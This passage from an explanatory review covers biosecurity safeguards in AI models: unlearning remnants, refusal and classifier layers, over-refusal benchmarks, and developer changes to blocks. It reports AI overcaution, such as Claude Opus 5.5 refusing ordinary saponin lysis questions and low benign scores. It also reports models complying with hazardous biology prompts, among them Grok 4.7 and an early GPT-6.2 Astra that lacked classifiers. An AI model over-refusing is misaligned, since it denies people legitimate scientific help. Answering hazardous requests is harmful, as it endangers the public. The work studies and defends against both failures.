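Cloud and colleagues count this as a success because the remaining loss was much larger on the hazardous papers than on ordinary text. That is fair, but the 89% could have several causes. A model that has become bad at English predicts every paper badly, so some of the improvement must come from regaining general ability. Some may have come from the two hazardous documents, and some from virology knowledge outside the deleted region. The published results don't include a measurement between the repair and the retraining, which would be needed to separate these effects.

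The test is also worth running on newer methods, because the weights they leave in place may retain some restricted knowledge. In GRAM, text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, but some of it also trains the shared weights, because this makes the model better at the subject when the module is on. The shared weights may still contain some virology after the developer removes the virology module. Shilov and colleagues stop labelled text from training the weights that remain, but unlabelled biology text can still train them. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, they estimated that those weights learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as they would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, less than 1% as many.

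Such small remnants may be too weak for a repair to restore. But a released model usually gets further training to follow instructions and behave well, and Roland and colleagues write that they do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation.

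## Refusals and filters in released systems when over-blocking is corrected

Filtering and unlearning aim to produce a model that lacks hazardous knowledge, but the developers of the most capable released systems rely more on blocking access to that knowledge. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and computer security and is open to everyone, while organisations that work in biomedical research or computer security can apply to use Mythos. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, except that the public would use an edited model.

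Blocks also cause collateral damage through over-refusal, the refusal of harmless questions. If the developer loosens a block to correct this, hazardous answers may get through too.

### Two layers of safeguards

The inner layer is the model's trained tendency to refuse. The outer layer consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

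Refusals and filters can block answers without changing what the model knows. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined several versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. The safeguards affected which questions the model would answer, but had little effect on how well it answered them. On a difficult virology test, four versions scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered, while human experts scored 21.6%.

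### A refusal of ordinary biology

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick documented a case of over-refusal in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). In September 2026 they asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, and why it works best in a salty solution. Laboratories use this technique to remove human DNA so they can identify the microbes in the sample.

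Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released that week, refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their answers between 60% and 85%. Opus 5.5 shows users a notice when its safeguards have flagged a session, so the refusal probably came from a classifier rather than the model.

One question can't show how often this happens, but Constantinides and Quick also found the safeguards on Claude models erratic. An Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA and, in the same week, freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Safeguards that make both kinds of mistake are poor at separating harmless questions from hazardous ones, and improving that separation could reduce over-refusal without letting more hazardous answers through.

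### How BioTIER measures both kinds of error

The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether a system is careful or simply refuses everything. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, compared 19 models on 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set had the same framing and differed only in risk. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and three models failed to refuse even the 15 extra prompts that every model should refuse.

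Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, introduced a test that scores the two kinds of error separately. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance:** 249 prompts on a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which a system should refuse to discuss with general users.
- **Biomedical dual-use research:** 149 prompts on legitimate research that someone could misuse. A system should refuse these to the public but answer them for verified scientists.
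- **Related Biology:** 144 harmless prompts, which a system should always answer.

The test gives each system two scores:

refusal score = share of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers that the system refuses

benign score = share of the 144 Related Biology prompts that the system answers

In the original study, Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. They counted a response as a refusal if a filter blocked it or if at least two of three language models judged that it left out what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer.

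Ten of the 24 themes in the Related Biology tier are deliberately close to the boundary with hazardous material. A benign score of 40% therefore shows damage to people's access to adjacent knowledge, not that a system refuses 60% of everyday biology questions.

Among the 52 models in the study, refusal scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, while most benign scores were above 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest refusal score and the lowest benign score (76.3%), and the other models that refused hazardous prompts most often also tended to refuse harmless ones most often. This looks like a trade-off, but differences between models don't show what happens when a developer corrects over-blocking in one of them. That would require testing the same system before and after the correction.

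### What happened when developers changed the blocks

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It then rewrote the rules for what its classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests.

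The announcement gives much less information about hazardous requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but did not report how often it missed such content. After the correction, Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports both benign and refusal scores for a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Its benign score rose from 37.3% on October 29, 2026, to 56.7% on November 5, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. This means the system answered about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts and still refused all but about four of the 398 hazardous ones.

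The table compares this with the other changes that SecureBio's researchers have published.

| System | Period in 2026 | Refusal score | Benign score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | Near 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Between 97% and 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
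| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |

The Opus 5.5 result is the best evidence from a released system that a developer can correct over-blocking without unblocking hazardous answers. But when researchers retrained edited models, scores on harmless and hazardous material often rose together.

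The trade-off was much worse for Grok 4.7. The number of hazardous prompts it answered rose from about 46 to about 80, while its benign score, already close to the maximum, rose only slightly. Nobody outside the company knows whether the change was meant to reduce over-refusal, but if it was, it achieved very little.

A simplified, invented example helps explain how the two results could differ. Suppose a classifier rates the risk of every request from 0 to 100 and blocks those above a threshold. Hazardous requests all get ratings above 60, and harmless ones range from 0 to 70. With the threshold at 20, the system blocks many harmless requests. Raising it to 50 frees those rated between 20 and 50 and lets nothing hazardous through. Raising it to 70 frees the remaining harmless requests, but also the hazardous ones rated between 60 and 70. Freeing all the harmless requests without letting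 any hazardous ones through would require a classifier that separates the two kinds better.

Anthropic similarly says that its own classifiers have a safety margin, meaning that they block some requests that are very likely harmless. Opus 5.5 began with a wide margin, which may still have been in place in early November, when the model refused about 62 of the 144 harmless prompts. The model's result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if Anthropic tried to raise the benign score to 98%.

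The refusal score also has limits as a measure of safety. BioTIER's requests are all direct, in English and contained in a single message, so the score doesn't measure how a system handles disguised requests. It also doesn't measure whether answers are accurate or useful. An average over 398 prompts can hide a gap in one topic, just as average MMLU scores hid the loss of virology in edited models. Marshall and colleagues found that a single theme, which they don't name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts answered by each of the four models with the highest refusal scores.

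Averages can hide over-refusal too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" on the company's standard evaluations. Five weeks later, SecureBio found that the system refused most of BioTIER's harmless prompts. The two findings could both be accurate, since the standard evaluations cover many subjects besides biology and may not include the outer classifiers. But a biologist who relied on the first finding would have expected far fewer refusals from the product.

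Blocks can also become stricter, and the effect on harmless requests seems to vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more hazardous prompts in July than in May, yet answered about as many harmless ones. By contrast, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that its stricter classifier for computer security would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This difference would be expected if harmless and hazardous requests are harder to separate in computer security than in biology, as the experiments on edited models also suggest. However, Anthropic's statement gives no figures, and the two cases involve different companies and classifiers.

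### A change that the outer layer concealed

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the inner layer, the model's own refusals, can change while the system as a whole appears unchanged. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before its public release. Some versions had all the safeguards intended for the public product. In another, OpenAI had switched off the outer biology classifiers, leaving only the model's own refusals.

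On one test, this early version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% in the same situation. SecureBio reported the finding on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. With classifiers off, the updated version refused every request on the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, because their classifiers blocked the requests.

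SecureBio doesn't say why the early version refused so rarely or what OpenAI changed, so the case is not evidence that a repair weakened the model's refusals. But it shows that a test of the finished product can miss an almost complete loss of refusals in the underlying model. A developer who trained a model to refuse fewer harmless questions and then tested it only behind its classifiers could miss the same problem.

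The model's own refusals matter even when the classifiers work well. SecureBio points out that someone might find a way around the classifiers, and that a developer may switch them off for trusted users. The refusals would then be the only safeguard against giving those users a hazardous answer.

The update may also have made the model too strict, which this test couldn't detect because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on a set of requests that it should refuse. To check, one would need to compare the model's answers to harmless biology questions before and after the update, again with the classifiers off.

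### Why outsiders can't identify the cause

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether the model or its classifier has changed, because a classifier block usually appears as an error or a notice, while the model's own refusal appears as an ordinary reply. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on BioTIER were classifier blocks in May, but almost all were in July. SecureBio traced the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to their classifiers in the same way. The timing of the Opus 5.5 change also fits Anthropic's November 9 statement that it had continued to reduce false positives from its classifiers.

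This narrows down the cause but doesn't identify it. Anthropic might have retrained the classifier, rewritten its rules or moved its threshold, and any of these would produce much the same scores. It might also have made several changes in the same week. If one of them had weakened the model's own refusals, the classifiers could still have kept the refusal score near 99%, as classifiers kept it at 100% for the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

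The account an evaluator uses may also matter. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI writes that it trained the model so that its refusals can be made stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could therefore get different responses to the same question even if nobody had updated the system. An evaluator who sends hundreds of hazardous prompts presumably risks being flagged.

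For the same reasons, a score from a system's launch goes out of date. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a refusal score of 64.6% on BioTIER, the second highest of 13 models. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models, the scores of three had changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks, which would be enough to change such a ranking. Regular tests can reveal such a change, but only the developer can reverse updates one at a time to see which caused it.

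### An experiment in which the cause is known

Researchers who train models themselves know what they changed. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small open-weight models that had already learned to refuse unsafe requests. These models had between 0.6 and 4 billion weights. The training data consisted of 1,000 harmless questions and answers, in English or one of eight translations. In all, the study covered 357 models.

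They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics and counted how many it complied with. The table shows the English results for the smallest model from each family, before and after fine-tuning in three of the languages.

| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
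| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Training on the same harmless material made two of the models comply with more unsafe requests and the third, Qwen, with fewer. Qwen's improvement may not be real, because it also became less likely to comply with harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training damaged it. The rise in Gemma is harder to dismiss because a gentler version of the training also raised its compliance, to between 36.8% and 44.8%.

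Compliance with unsafe requests rose in some models as their general ability, measured by a short version of MMLU, improved, and in others as it declined. A developer who saw that a model's general ability was intact after an update would therefore have learned little about its refusals.

The language of the test mattered too. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, the larger Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before. But fine-tuning in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer unsafe requests in English. BioTIER tests only in English, so an increase in compliance in another language would not affect its scores.

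Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far the training had moved the models' internal distinction between unsafe and harmless requests. At a late layer of each network, they calculated:

safety direction = average representation of unsafe requests − average representation of harmless requests

They compared this direction before and after fine-tuning. In the two Llama models, compliance rose most when the direction moved least. In the larger Gemma and Qwen models, small movements accompanied more refusals. English fine-tuning moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, but often left compliance closest to its original level. So a small change inside a model does not guarantee that its refusals have survived. Similarly, the distance between weights was a poor guide to how much knowledge returned in edited language models.

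These results concern ordinary fine-tuning, not training designed to correct over-refusal, and the models are tiny compared with Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The unsafe requests also cover many topics besides biology. Training aimed at over-refusal may well do better. *FalseReject*, an earlier study cited by Marshall and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on structured reasoning could reduce over-refusal without making models less safe. Still, the results are good evidence that harmless training can change what a model refuses, and that its developer can't assume the direction of the change.

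### Testing before the weights are public

If a correction goes too far, a company that runs its own system can tighten a classifier. This doesn't work for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because other people can run the model without any classifiers and train it as they like. The developer therefore has to test what later training could do before releasing the weights.

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained it further to bring out its most dangerous abilities. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" level of risk in biology and computer security. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release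 it.

OpenAI was estimating the worst that someone could do without the model's refusals, so the conclusion holds even if later training removes them. But it assumes the model's limited abilities in 2025. For a more capable model, the same kind of test could give a developer reason to keep the weights private or to leave hazardous material out of the training data.
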